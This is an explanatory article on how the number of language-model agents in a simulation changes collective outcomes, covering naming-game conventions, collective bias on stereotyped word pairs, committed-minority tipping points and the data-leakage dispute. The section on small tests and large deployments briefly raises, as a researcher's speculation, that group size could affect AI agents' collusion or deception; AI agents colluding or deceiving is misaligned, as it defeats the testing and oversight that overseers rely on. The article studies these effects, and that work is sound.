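# How population size changes collective behaviour in simulations of language-model agents

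## Agents, populations and why their number might matter

In a simulation of language-model agents, copies of a large language model, a program trained to continue text, interact while researchers record what the group does. Each copy, called an agent, receives a prompt describing its situation and returns a choice, a message or an action. The population size, N, is the number of agents that can influence one another. Experiments so far have used between two and a million agents, and in several of them the group's behaviour changes as N grows.

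Some researchers build such populations as stand-ins for people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes this work as the study of how individual decisions and interactions give rise to collective phenomena, often where experiments on real people would be slow, costly or ethically difficult. Others study the agents for their own sake, because AI agents have begun to interact in real applications. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) do this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* and do not treat their agents as proxies for humans.

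In classical agent-based models, which *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) treats as the forerunners of language-model simulations, researchers wrote simple decision rules for individuals and observed the larger patterns that followed. A language-model agent's rule is instead whatever the model tends to output for a given prompt, so researchers have to measure it, and it can change with the prompt's wording. A single word in a personality description can fundamentally change how an agent acts, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

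### What goes into a simulation

The experiments of Flint Ashery and colleagues are a good worked example because they are so simple. Their standard population has 24 agents. The software repeatedly draws two agents at random; each picks a name from a list, and they score points if the names match. The prompt contains the rules, the agent's recent history and the required answer format, but no mention of a wider population.

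The agent's memory is part of that prompt. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software pastes in a record of what each player chose in the last five interactions, whether the choices matched, and the score. Some simulations use much richer memories. In Generative Agents, a 2023 system by Park and colleagues, agents store experiences as text, retrieve the relevant ones, write higher-level reflections on them and make plans. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of cooperation under survival pressure, uses a plain log of past actions, citing evidence that such logs are enough to produce rich social behaviour in simpler settings.

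The designer also decides which agents interact. Agents may meet in random pairs, exchange messages only with their neighbours in a network, or see every other agent's current opinion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, used the last arrangement, in which one agent at a time receives a list of all the others' opinions and then picks its own.

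Researchers describe the whole group with a few numbers. In a game of matching names, they can track the success rate, which is the share of recent interactions in which the names matched. For two opinions, De Marzo and colleagues use the average opinion m = (N₊ − N₋)/N, where N₊ and N₋ count the supporters of each side. If 40 of 50 agents hold the first opinion and 10 the second, m is 0.6. The absolute value of m is the level of coordination, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. A thousand agents need far more interactions than ten before everyone has had a turn, so researchers usually measure time in population rounds, each consisting of N interactions or updates.

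The agents' choices are partly random because the software draws each answer from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Two runs with identical settings can therefore end differently, so researchers repeat each simulation many times. An agent's *individual bias* is the preference it shows before it has interacted with anyone, measured by asking it many times with an empty memory. A population's *collective bias*, which can differ from its agents' individual bias, is its tendency over many runs to settle on one option more often than an equally good alternative.

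### What "emergent" means

In this literature, an emergent pattern is a group pattern that local interactions produce and that is not present in any one agent. The standard example is a convention, which is one of several equally good options that a whole population comes to use, such as greeting with a handshake rather than a bow. In the matching game, each agent is only trying to match its current partner, and agreement across the group is a by-product.

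Researchers take their slogan for this idea from the title of a paper by the physicist Philip Anderson, *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone could work out the behaviour of large systems from those laws. At each level of complexity, he wrote, "entirely new properties appear". One of his examples depends only on size. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid that flips inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar pyramid twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate, although in theory it must. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms stays in whichever form it started, even though the same laws allow it to flip.

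Later experiments show that some populations of agents get stuck in a comparable way. Anderson was wary of such comparisons and allowed that there may be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and in cultural ones. His essay gives researchers a reason to look for effects of size, but it does not establish whether a given population of agents has any.

### Three ways the number can matter

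The simplest effect of size is that chance averages out. Suppose each agent picks option A with probability 55%, independently of the others, and the majority decides. Among three agents, A wins if two or three pick it, which has probability 0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 57%. Among 101 agents A wins about 84% of the time, and among 1,001 about 99.9%. Each agent's probability of picking A is the same in all three groups, but the share that picks A varies less in larger ones. A loses only if its share falls more than 5 percentage points below 55%, and the share typically differs from 55% by about 29 points among three agents, 5 among 101 and 1.6 among 1,001.

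Under the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, if independent voters are each somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. By the same mathematics, if agents vote independently and each slightly prefers one option, the majority of a large group will almost certainly choose it. If the agents have no preference, either option is equally likely to win at any group size.

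Agents that interact are not independent, so these percentages do not apply to them. In a small group, copying can turn one word's lucky start into a consensus. In a large group, such accidents mostly cancel before they can spread, and any bias in the agents' responses has time to take effect. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, isolated the effect of population size. They measured a model's response probabilities for every possible memory and used the same probabilities for every population size. Any difference between their small and large groups is therefore a *finite-size effect*, meaning a difference between a small population and a very large one made of identical agents.

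Population size can also change how each agent behaves, because it can change what the prompt contains. In the set-up of De Marzo and colleagues, an agent in a group of ten reads nine opinions and an agent in a group of a thousand reads 999. For most of the models they tested, the majority's influence weakened once groups became large enough. However, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of three newer models in groups of 20 to 500, where the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly with group size and the agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. These changes are separate from the averaging out of random variation in larger groups, so an experimenter could look for them in a single agent by showing it the same 60–40 split among ten others and then among a thousand.

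Finally, a larger group can have more internal structure. Two agents form one pair, 24 can form 276, and 1,000 can form 499,500. Most agents in a population of 1,000 will deal with only a few of the others, so the pattern of contacts can itself affect how the group behaves. Agents can also specialise, for example by passing messages between clusters or enforcing rules. Anderson guessed that specialisation of function might be a further stage in the growth of complexity, though he called this piling "speculation on speculation". There is firmer support in human history. De Marzo and colleagues cite research that puts the upper limit for informal human groups at 150 to 300 members, and note that societies grew beyond that by building institutions.

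All of these can operate at once. If researchers raise N while also lengthening the prompt and adding a network, they may find a real change but be unable to tell what caused it.

### Conventions and tipping points before language models

The experiments on agents copy earlier ones on people, some of them by the same researchers. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited volunteers online and asked pairs of them to name a photograph of a face. A match earned each player 50 cents and a mismatch cost each 25. Players could type any name, saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know how many others were playing.

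In groups of 24, the outcome depended on who could meet whom. Where each person had only four fixed neighbours, local clusters settled on different names, and after 25 rounds the most popular name had on average a third of the group. Where anyone could meet anyone, one name passed 60% by round 12 and became universal between rounds 20 and 22. Freely mixing groups of 48 also agreed every time, and so did one group of 96, on a similar timescale. Centola and Baronchelli had expected that larger size might prevent agreement, since more people bring more competing names and each player meets a smaller fraction of the rest. A single trial at the largest size is weak evidence, but the results suggest that between 24 and 96 people, the network mattered more than the number.

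Once a convention exists, a *committed minority* may try to overturn it. Its members always give the same answer, whatever the others do. The *tipping point*, or critical mass, is the share of the population that must be committed for everyone else to switch. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, found the tipping point in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Each agent holds opinion A, opinion B or both. A random speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents keep only that opinion. Otherwise, the listener adds it to its own. Everyone starts with B except the committed agents, who always hold A.

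Xie and colleagues first used mean-field theory, which tracks the share of agents in each state in a very large, fully mixed population and ignores chance fluctuations. They found a tipping point at 9.79% of agents committed to A. Above it, the whole population adopts A. Just below it, about 65% of agents still hold B alone, and in the equations this state lasts indefinitely. In a finite population, chance fluctuations eventually carry everyone over to A even when the committed minority is below the tipping point. The expected wait then grows exponentially with the population size N, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the tipping point, it grows only with the logarithm of N. A committed 5% might therefore convert a small group by chance but have no realistic prospect of converting a large one.

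People were harder to sway. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30, let each group settle on a name, and then introduced confederates who promoted a different one. The largest minority of confederates that failed to change the name made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. With minorities below 25%, an average of 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. With minorities of 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the group adopted it. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

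The higher figure probably reflects a different rule of behaviour. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their players, a person picks the name that promises the best reward given roughly the last 12 interactions, and shorter memories lower the tipping point. They ran this model with populations from 20 to 100,000 and found that size barely changed the tipping point. Chance blurs the threshold in populations below 1,000, but above that size it is sharp and constant. They also stressed that 25% is not a universal value. Baronchelli (2017), in *The Emergence of Consensus*, reports thresholds from 10% to 40% in versions of the naming model where individuals differ in commitment. In some models the threshold nearly disappears. When Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, let committed agents move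 around a network, the minority nearly always won given enough time. A reported tipping point therefore depends partly on how long the researchers waited.

In these human experiments, group size had little visible effect on whether a group could agree, but in *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) found that it had a large effect on what groups agreed on. They assigned 1,480 people to 80 pairs and to 15 groups each of 6, 8, 24 and 50, to test whether separate groups would invent the same vocabulary. In every round, one player saw three shapes from a smooth continuum and typed a label of at most six characters for one of them, and a partner used the label to guess which shape was meant. On average, two pairs shared only 6% of their labels, while groups of 24 shared 35% and groups of 50 shared half. Extra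 rounds entrenched the differences between pairs.

Guilbeault and colleagues explain this by combining the averaging of chance with the tipping point. A few labels, such as "crab" and "bunny", occur to many people independently, while most labels occur to hardly anyone. In a pair, one player's unusual label is already used by half the population, so it can easily stick. In a group of 50, unusual labels stay isolated, but several people are likely to think of "crab", and it spreads from there. To check that "crab" won because it was common and not because it suited the shapes especially well, the researchers planted confederates, making up 37% of each of six groups of 24, who used the rare label "sumo" for the same shapes. "Sumo" beat "crab" every time, which showed that a coordinated minority could still determine the outcome in large groups, even though those groups were otherwise predictable.

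### Small tests, large deployments

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time. Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London, announcing the journal version of the group-size study in 2026, wrote that safety evaluations almost always describe one agent responding alone, and that tests of groups use one fixed size. The university was publicising its own researchers' work, so it had an interest in stressing this gap, but most of the studies that Flint and colleagues reviewed have a similar limitation, because they compare a single agent with a population of only one size. Multi-agent systems are already used in finance, energy, defence and social media, and the number of agents may grow far beyond anything testers have tried.

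It is less certain than the announcement suggests that this matters for safety. Flint, quoted there, sees no reason why size should not also affect collusion or deception, but his experiments measured which of two words a population adopts. How much a test on a few agents can reveal about thousands depends on why size matters. If small and large groups differ only because of chance, a tester can measure how one agent responds in each situation and calculate how larger groups will behave. If longer prompts change how the agents behave, the tester has to use prompts as long as those in deployment, but may be able to test one agent at a time. Effects that depend on roles or networks are harder to test, because a small group may not contain the relevant roles or connections.

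## Conventions and tipping points in groups of 24 to 200 agents

Small groups of agents can settle on a shared convention and later abandon it under pressure from a minority. Much of the evidence comes from a matching game that Flint Ashery and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in May 2025, in which nearly every population had 24 or 48 agents.

### The naming game

Researchers call this kind of game a *naming game*. The paired agents tried to choose the same name, usually a single letter from a list of ten. A match gave each agent 100 points and a mismatch took 50 from each. The software shuffled the list for every agent at every interaction, so that no letter had the advantage of always being listed first. It also added up each agent's score over the five interactions in the agent's memory, because models of that generation were poor at arithmetic.

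The prompt described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2". The model had to say which letter Player 1 should pick to maximise its own points, given Player 2's behaviour. Player 2 was in fact a different agent almost every time, but the prompt did not mention this or that there was a group. The model had to give its letter before its reason, so that the wording of the reason could not influence the choice.

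Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game with four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Every population consisted of copies of a single model. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

At first the agents rarely matched, and several letters were about equally popular. Then one letter quickly became dominant. With three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by about population round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Each agent had about 30 turns in 15 rounds, since each round had 24 interactions with two agents in each.

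To see whether larger groups would also agree, Flint Ashery and colleagues ran Llama 3 in populations of up to 200. These reached consensus in a similar number of population rounds to the smaller groups. At that pace, an agent in the largest group had met at most 30 or so of the 199 others by the time everyone agreed, so the convention must have spread mostly between agents that had never played each other. The researchers tested only one model at these sizes and measured only the speed of agreement. They studied which letters win, and how easily a minority can overturn them, only in the smaller groups.

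### How a group acquires a preference that no agent started with

Over many runs, some of the ten letters became the convention far more often than others, although all would have worked equally well and each should have been chosen about a tenth of the time. The most common letters differed from model to model.

The agents' initial preferences can explain only some of the cases in which a population favours particular letters. When the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents with empty memories overwhelmingly picked A, and their populations also settled on A. With ten letters that did not include A, Llama 2 and Claude agents showed no measurable preference on their first move, but their populations still favoured particular letters.

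Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with only two letters, Q and M. They asked each of the four models for its first pick at least 5,000 times. Each model picked M between 48.7% and 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Yet populations settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. M is therefore the *strong word*, the one that populations settle on more often, and Q is the *weak word*.

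Claude's 26 to 14 split is weak evidence of a collective bias, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The evidence is also weak for another word pair, F and J. Llama 3 populations chose F in 24 of 40 runs, which the researchers count as a collective bias, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. With X against Y, and with Alice against Bob, Llama 3 populations chose the same option in all 40 runs. Strong collective bias was common in these tests, but it depended on the model and the words.

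Flint Ashery and colleagues report the probability of each choice in a Llama 3.1 agent's first three interactions, so readers can follow the bias as it forms.

On its first move the agent has no memory, and it picks M 50.8% of the time.

On its second move, an agent remembers one exchange. It repeats its letter 99.4% of the time if the two letters matched, and switches to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time if they differed. Averaged over the four possible memories, its chance of picking M is 48.7%, which is still not a significant preference.

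An agent can have 16 possible memories by its third move, but eight account for nearly all cases because agents almost always repeat their letter after a match and switch letters after a mismatch. These eight form four pairs, each made up of one memory and the same memory with the two letters swapped. If the agent treated the two letters alike, the two columns below would be equal.

| The agent's first two interactions | Chance of picking M next, if its last partner played M | Chance of picking Q next, if its last partner played Q |
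|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, then mismatch | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Match, then mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Mismatch, then match | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M is ahead in every row. Averaged over all eight memories, the chance of picking M is 56.3%, and almost four-fifths of the excess over 50% comes from the first row, where the agent has had two mismatches. Such an agent has played each letter once and seen each letter once, so its evidence is evenly balanced. It picks M 85% of the time if its latest partner played M, but picks Q only 45% of the time if its latest partner played Q.

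The bias then grows because M turns up more often, so agents that play M match more often, remember the match and play M again. Some agents also meet partners with more experience, who already lean further towards M, so 56.3% probably understates the bias. One move earlier, on the second move, the average leans slightly towards Q, the eventual loser, so a forecast based on that move would have been wrong.

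"No individual bias" is therefore true only in the narrow sense that an agent shows no bias before it has a history of playing with others. The probabilities in the table describe how one agent responds to a given memory, so the bias is already present in the individual. A test of first moves alone will miss it, but a tester could find it without running a population by giving a single agent the right memories.

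Flint Ashery and colleagues also looked for the bias in a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When this model chose between two random six-character strings, it picked the favoured one 50.6% of the time on the first move and 63.0% on the second, so instruction tuning cannot be the only source of such bias. Llama 3 populations also reached a biased consensus when the researchers rewrote the rules as a narrative or a bulleted list and replaced the letters with random strings.

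### How many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention

In the tipping experiments, the researchers started every population in full agreement by filling each agent's memory with successful matches on one letter. They then committed some of the agents to the other letter. The convention counted as overturned once 95% of the last 3N interactions (72 in a group of 24) were matches. For all the models except Llama 3, this had to happen within 30 population rounds. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned the convention.

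| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M, the strong word | Needed to overturn Q, the weak word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The reported range of 2% to 67% runs from one agent among 48 to 16 among 24. Sixteen out of 24 is a majority, so the term "committed minority" no longer applies. In three of the models, the strong word was harder to displace than the weak one. In Claude's populations, five agents were enough to displace either word, which fits these populations' much weaker collective bias.

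Llama 3.1 populations that started in full agreement on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. The probabilities for an agent's third move may explain this drift. An agent plays M about 1.1% of the time after two matches on Q, but plays Q only 0.1% of the time after two matches on M. An agent that has matched on Q and then meets an agent playing M switches to M 94% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because the agents in the tipping experiments had longer memories, but they show how a few stray Ms could spread through a group.

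Comparisons between the models need some care because the Llama 3 populations were twice as large as the others, their agents remembered three interactions instead of five, and the researchers ran each condition three times instead of ten. Centola and colleagues found in their model of human players that shorter memories lower the tipping point, so the set-up may partly explain Llama 3's low tipping point. The percentages are also coarse, since each committed agent in a group of 24 accounts for 4.2 percentage points.

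These tipping points appeared in groups of 24 and 48, but Flint Ashery and colleagues tested each model at only one size, so the results do not show whether tipping depends on population size. One agent is 4.2% of a population of 24, so an experiment at that size also cannot distinguish a convention that 1% could overturn from one that needed 4%.

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) played the game with a much larger group of 10,000 freely mixing agents, using stored response probabilities instead of live calls to the models. Thresholds still varied widely between models and words. The medians ranged from 0.2% of the population, or about 20 agents, for Llama 3.1's weak words to 43.5% for the strong words of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The study used different word pairs and a different test for when a convention has flipped,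 so comparing its thresholds with those from smaller groups cannot isolate the effect of population size.

Results were similarly uneven in a separate test at the original size of 24 agents. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used twelve open-weight models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Ten of the twelve formed conventions, and he tested committed minorities of 10% to 40% in nine of those ten. Two models tipped at 20%, five needed 30% or more, and two did not tip even at 40%. Conventions could also depend on superficial details such as formatting. When Bin Tareaf presented the agents' character descriptions as a table instead of a sentence, Microsoft's Phi-3 went from forming a convention in 90% of runs to never forming one.

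### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) disputed the central claim of the *Science Advances* paper. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, they argued that the consensus was either built into the simulation or copied from the models' training data.

Barrie and Törnberg found that the simulation code includes a rule from the classical naming game, a mathematical model in which each agent keeps a list of the words it knows. After a match, both agents delete every word except the one that matched. Their first criticism is that this rule makes further matches on the same word more likely by construction, so consensus is trivial.

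This charge seems to apply to the agents in the theoretical naming game, which Flint Ashery and colleagues ran for comparison, rather than to their language-model agents. The documentation in *AI-norms*, cjbarrie's copy of the code, describes the file in question as one of two scripts that generate data for the theoretical game. The language-model agents have no word list to prune. They see all the available words every time, and in the formal description that Flint and colleagues gave later, a new interaction pushes the oldest one out of a full memory. If a language-model agent repeats a letter that has just worked, that is the model's own response. Oddly, the original team did not make this point in their reply, but defended the rule as a standard part of the game.

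The charge of *data leakage* is harder to dismiss. The text that language models learn from probably includes the research on coordination games, so an agent may recognise the set-up and reproduce what it has read about how players behave. This would look the same as agents working out a convention for themselves, which is what "observationally equivalent" means in the title. In the abstract, Barrie and Törnberg go further and call the results "better explained by data leakage".

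Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules from the original prompt, without any history of play, and asked three questions: whether the set-up resembled any known model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Each model answered ten times. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers, and Barrie and Törnberg checked its sorting by hand. Most models' answers identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the convergence correctly. In the answer that Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 predicted that rational players would lock in to their first successful choice.

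In June 2025 the original team replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) that the models' answers seemed to be about two players. In GPT-4.1's answer, "global" convergence referred to one pair repeatedly making the same choice. The team repeated the test five times on each of eight models, but replaced the last question with one about whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population. All 40 answers described a two-player game. Most naming-game research involves populations, so answers based on it might have been expected to mention one.

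They also argued that the strategy the models recommend would prevent consensus. Early in the game, different pairs match on different letters, such as Q, M and F. If every agent then kept using the letter that first worked for it, the population would stay permanently divided.

The Llama 3.1 probabilities support this argument. An agent that has matched once and then fails to match abandons the successful letter between 84% and 94% of the time, so one success does not lock it into that letter. Suppose every agent always followed the rule that describes its second move so well, repeating its letter after a match and copying its partner after a mismatch. An agent playing Q and one playing M would then swap letters when they met, so the number of agents on each letter would never change and a divided group would stay divided.

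The simple rule also fails for committed minorities. A committed agent never switches but can convert others, so under this rule even one would eventually convert the whole group, and ten among 24 would take only about four population rounds on average. Llama 2 populations with ten committed agents still had not switched after 30 rounds, even when the established word was the weak one. Both the consensus and the thresholds must therefore depend on how agents respond to longer and more mixed histories, which Barrie and Törnberg's questions did not cover.

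Collective bias is also hard to explain as a memory of published research. The theory of coordination games gives no reason for M to beat Q, or for the margin to be 40 to 0 in one model and 26 to 14 in another. Ashery and colleagues add that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a working convention on Q without outside pressure, the opposite of what the models recommended when asked. Some agents in the original experiments accepted a loss to hold down their partner's score, as if they were facing an opponent, which an agent applying the textbook strategy for a coordination game would not do.

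Their argument from committed minorities is weaker. They say that agents following a script would defend the existing convention, so the minority would fail. But a player who understands coordination games also knows to switch words when enough partners have, so one would expect the minority to succeed whether or not the agents were following a script.

### What the exchange leaves undecided

The two sides partly answer different questions. Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it spreads through a whole group by local interactions, with no central authority and no reward for group-wide agreement. The 24-agent populations meet that definition regardless of where the agents' habits come from. Barrie and Törnberg ask whether the models organise themselves as people do, and the origin of the habits matters to that question. They concede that people are an imperfect comparison too,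 since research has found that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

Neither set of questions can establish where the models' habits come from. The answers show what a model can say about the game when asked for a theory, but not whether it uses that knowledge when the prompt asks only for a letter. Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult to test conclusively. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have read about, or controlling the training data, but they doubt that either would be easy. They think disguising the familiar game with unusual symbols would probably not work, because a model could still recognise its structure.

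Another complication is that the game rewards agents for matching. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that such rewards were known to produce conventions long before language models existed. The experiment therefore cannot show where a model's norms come from. But explicit rewards do not seem to be essential. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026), populations of 24 GPT-4o agents played a naming game without them and still moved from an even mixture of labels towards a shared one. This makes it less likely that the agents are simply reacting to a familiar payoff table, though they might still recognise the task.

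Bin Tareaf tested recognition more directly by asking his twelve models whether they knew the experiments they were in. Their answers did not predict how they behaved. Twelve small models are too few to rule out a connection, but if recognition were driving the results, the test should probably have shown some sign of it.

He also found an explanation that neither side had stressed, which is that much of the models' agreement came from a shared preference for one label, as with Llama 3 and the letter A. In his first runs, every agent saw the ten names in the same order. Six models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his method could detect one. For the five models with full records, the first 20 interactions were all matches on the first name in the list, which looked like pure recall without negotiation. When he gave each agent its own shuffled list, the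 same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions, so some negotiation was taking place, but they still ended up on the same name as before.

Flint Ashery and colleagues had guarded against this by shuffling the letters and choosing pairs between which agents had no initial preference. Neither list order nor a shared first choice can explain the consensus, at least in the Q and M games. It is not known where the agents learned to respond to their memories as they do, but researchers can study the effect of population size without knowing this.

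## The same game with two to a million agents

The experiments with 24 to 200 agents called a language model for every choice, which kept the groups small. Flint and colleagues avoided this limit by recording how a model responds to every possible memory and reusing those responses at every population size. Their study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026, is the most direct test so far of how the number of agents affects a group. According to Quadir, the populations ranged from two agents to a million.

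### Four models and eleven pairs of words

The agents played the earlier naming game with the same rules, prompt and memory of five interactions, and always chose between just two words. The eleven pairs were her/his, he/she, man/woman, husband/wife, straight/gay, Black/White, White/African, American/Mexican, old/young, short/tall and less/more. They come from CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark of social stereotypes. The researchers picked them because language models were known to be biased on them, so the effects might be weaker for other pairs.

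The researchers ran every pair with four models: Microsoft's Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They typically ran each of the 44 combinations 1,000 times at each population size. A run with N agents ended when at least 98% of the last 3N interactions were matches, or after 1,000 population rounds without agreement. For a group of three, agreement meant nine matches in a row.

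The researchers also checked that the models understood the prompt. They generated 100 random memories for each model and asked it about the rules, the order of past moves and the scores. The models nearly always answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. They were worst at counting how often a player had used a word.

### A table in place of a model

Apart from the order in which the two words appear, an agent's choice in this game depends on its memory, and there are only so many memories it can have. Each remembered interaction contains two words, the agent's own and its partner's. Each of those is one of two options, so one interaction can have four forms and h interactions can have 4ʰ. Scores and matches add nothing to the count because they follow from the words. An agent starts with an empty memory and fills it up to a maximum of H interactions, so the total number of possible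 memories is

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4ᴴ = (4ᴴ⁺¹ − 1)/3.

For H = 5 this is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365.

For each of these memories, the researchers gave the model the matching prompt and read off its preference. A language model assigns a raw score to every possible next piece of text. The prompt requires the name first and the reason afterwards, so the name always comes at a known position. The researchers kept only the scores a and b of the two allowed words and converted them into a probability:

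P(first word) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)).

The temperature, T, controls how random the answers are. The simulations used T = 0.5, which sharpens preferences, so a 60–40 split at T = 1 becomes about 69–31.

After that, the simulation runs without the model. It draws two agents, looks up each one's memory in the table, picks a word for each using the stored probabilities, and adds the result to both memories. Simulating a million agents therefore takes no more model calls than simulating two.

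Flint and colleagues checked the table in two ways. First, they tested Phi-4 on the pair her/his with memory shortened to three interactions, which gives 64 possible full states. For each state, they collected 1,000 ordinary written answers and compared them with the probability stored in the table. The two differed significantly at the 5% level in 4 of the 64 states, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. In all four, the table favoured the same word as the written answers.

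They then ran whole populations with live calls, for two word pairs with Phi-4 and one with Llama, and compared the winners with those in 1,000 table-based runs. The results agreed closely, but with only 50 live runs at each size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama, the standard error can reach 7 and 11 percentage points, so this check could detect only large errors. The prompt doesn't mention population size, so there is no obvious reason for the table to become less accurate in bigger groups. But small errors could matter more in those groups, because even a slight bias toward one word can decide the winner.

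### Amplification, induction and reversal

Flint and colleagues first compared agents' initial preferences with the outcomes in groups of 24. They found three kinds of mismatch and gave an example of each that appeared with both Llama and GPT-4o.

- **Amplification.** Agents with empty memories lean towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations settle on "Mexican" more often than that lean alone would suggest.
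- **Induction.** Agents are neutral between "White" and "African", but populations favour "African". The researchers' criterion for neutrality is strict, allowing a first pick to deviate from 50% by only about 0.7 percentage points.
- **Reversal.** Agents initially prefer "straight" to "gay", but populations favour "gay".

The example of the letters Q and M already showed induction. Reversal is stranger because the group ends up using the word its members would have avoided at the start.

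The researchers compared these results with a simple version of the classical naming game, in which an agent that knows both words picks one of them with a fixed probability. That model produces only amplification, because a fixed preference cannot reverse. A language-model agent has a separate preference for each of the 1,365 possible memories, and its first pick shows only one of them. If the other preferences favour the other word, the group can come to favour that word too.

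The results also differed between language models. For each word pair, Llama populations of 24 settled on the same word almost every time, while GPT-4o populations had only mild biases. QwQ-32B agents started close to neutral, but their populations ranged from nearly unbiased to strongly biased. Phi-4 populations came closest to the classical model but still differed strongly from it on five of the eleven pairs. For the pair her/his, agents of all four models had nearly identical initial preferences, but QwQ-32B and Phi-4 populations converged on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

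### What a tester would see in 20 runs

For every model and pair, the favoured word won more often as the population grew. The researchers follow GPT-4o with White/African most closely, using 100,000 runs. The first two columns of the table give their results, and the others show what someone doing only 20 runs at each size could expect. A "clear bias" means that either word wins at least 15 of the 20 runs, which would happen about 4% of the time if both words were equally likely to win.

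| Population size | Chance that "African" wins | Average wins for "African" in 20 runs | Chance of seeing a clear bias | Chance of seeing 20 wins out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 12.0 | 13% | Almost none |
| 10 | 72.0% | 14.4 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 19.6 | Nearly 100% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) | 20.0 | Nearly 100% | At least 99% |

With three agents, the tester would typically see a 12–8 split for "African" and have no reason to suspect a bias. About one tester in eight would find "White" ahead. With ten agents, about half of testers would see the bias clearly. Reliably telling three agents from ten would take about 240 runs at each size. With 100 agents the bias is obvious, and two-thirds of testers would see "African" win every time. Those testers would probably call the outcome certain, although "White" still wins about one run in 50.

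In this example, small groups lean towards the option that wins in large ones, so a tester who did enough runs with three agents would forecast the right winner. But when Llama agents choose between "straight" and "gay", an individual agent prefers "straight", and the reversal to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more. Extra runs with two or three agents would only make a tester more confident of the wrong answer, which is why the researchers want tests to cover a range of sizes.

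### Why luck matters less in large groups

Suppose three neutral agents start to play. Two of them meet, and half the time their words match. When they do, both agents remember a success with that word and tend to repeat it, and the third agent can only play with these two. A single match has put two-thirds of the group on the same word, and runs at this size typically end within a few rounds.

In a population of 1,000, such accidents mostly cancel out and leave only a slight initial imbalance. Most agents then meet partners who disagree with them, and their choices depend on how the model responds to mixed memories. GPT-4o's responses to these memories must lean towards "African" on balance, since its first picks do not. The lean may be too weak to matter among three agents, but among 1,000 it can outweigh the initial imbalance. Each additional agent using "African" also makes others more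 likely to match on it.

The time that runs take to finish fits this account. Small populations settle quickly on either word. In medium-sized ones, some runs finish quickly while others stay mixed for a long time. In larger ones, the rare runs that end on the weak word take longer than the rest, as if moving against a pull toward the other word. In the largest, no runs end on the weak word, and all take about the same time.

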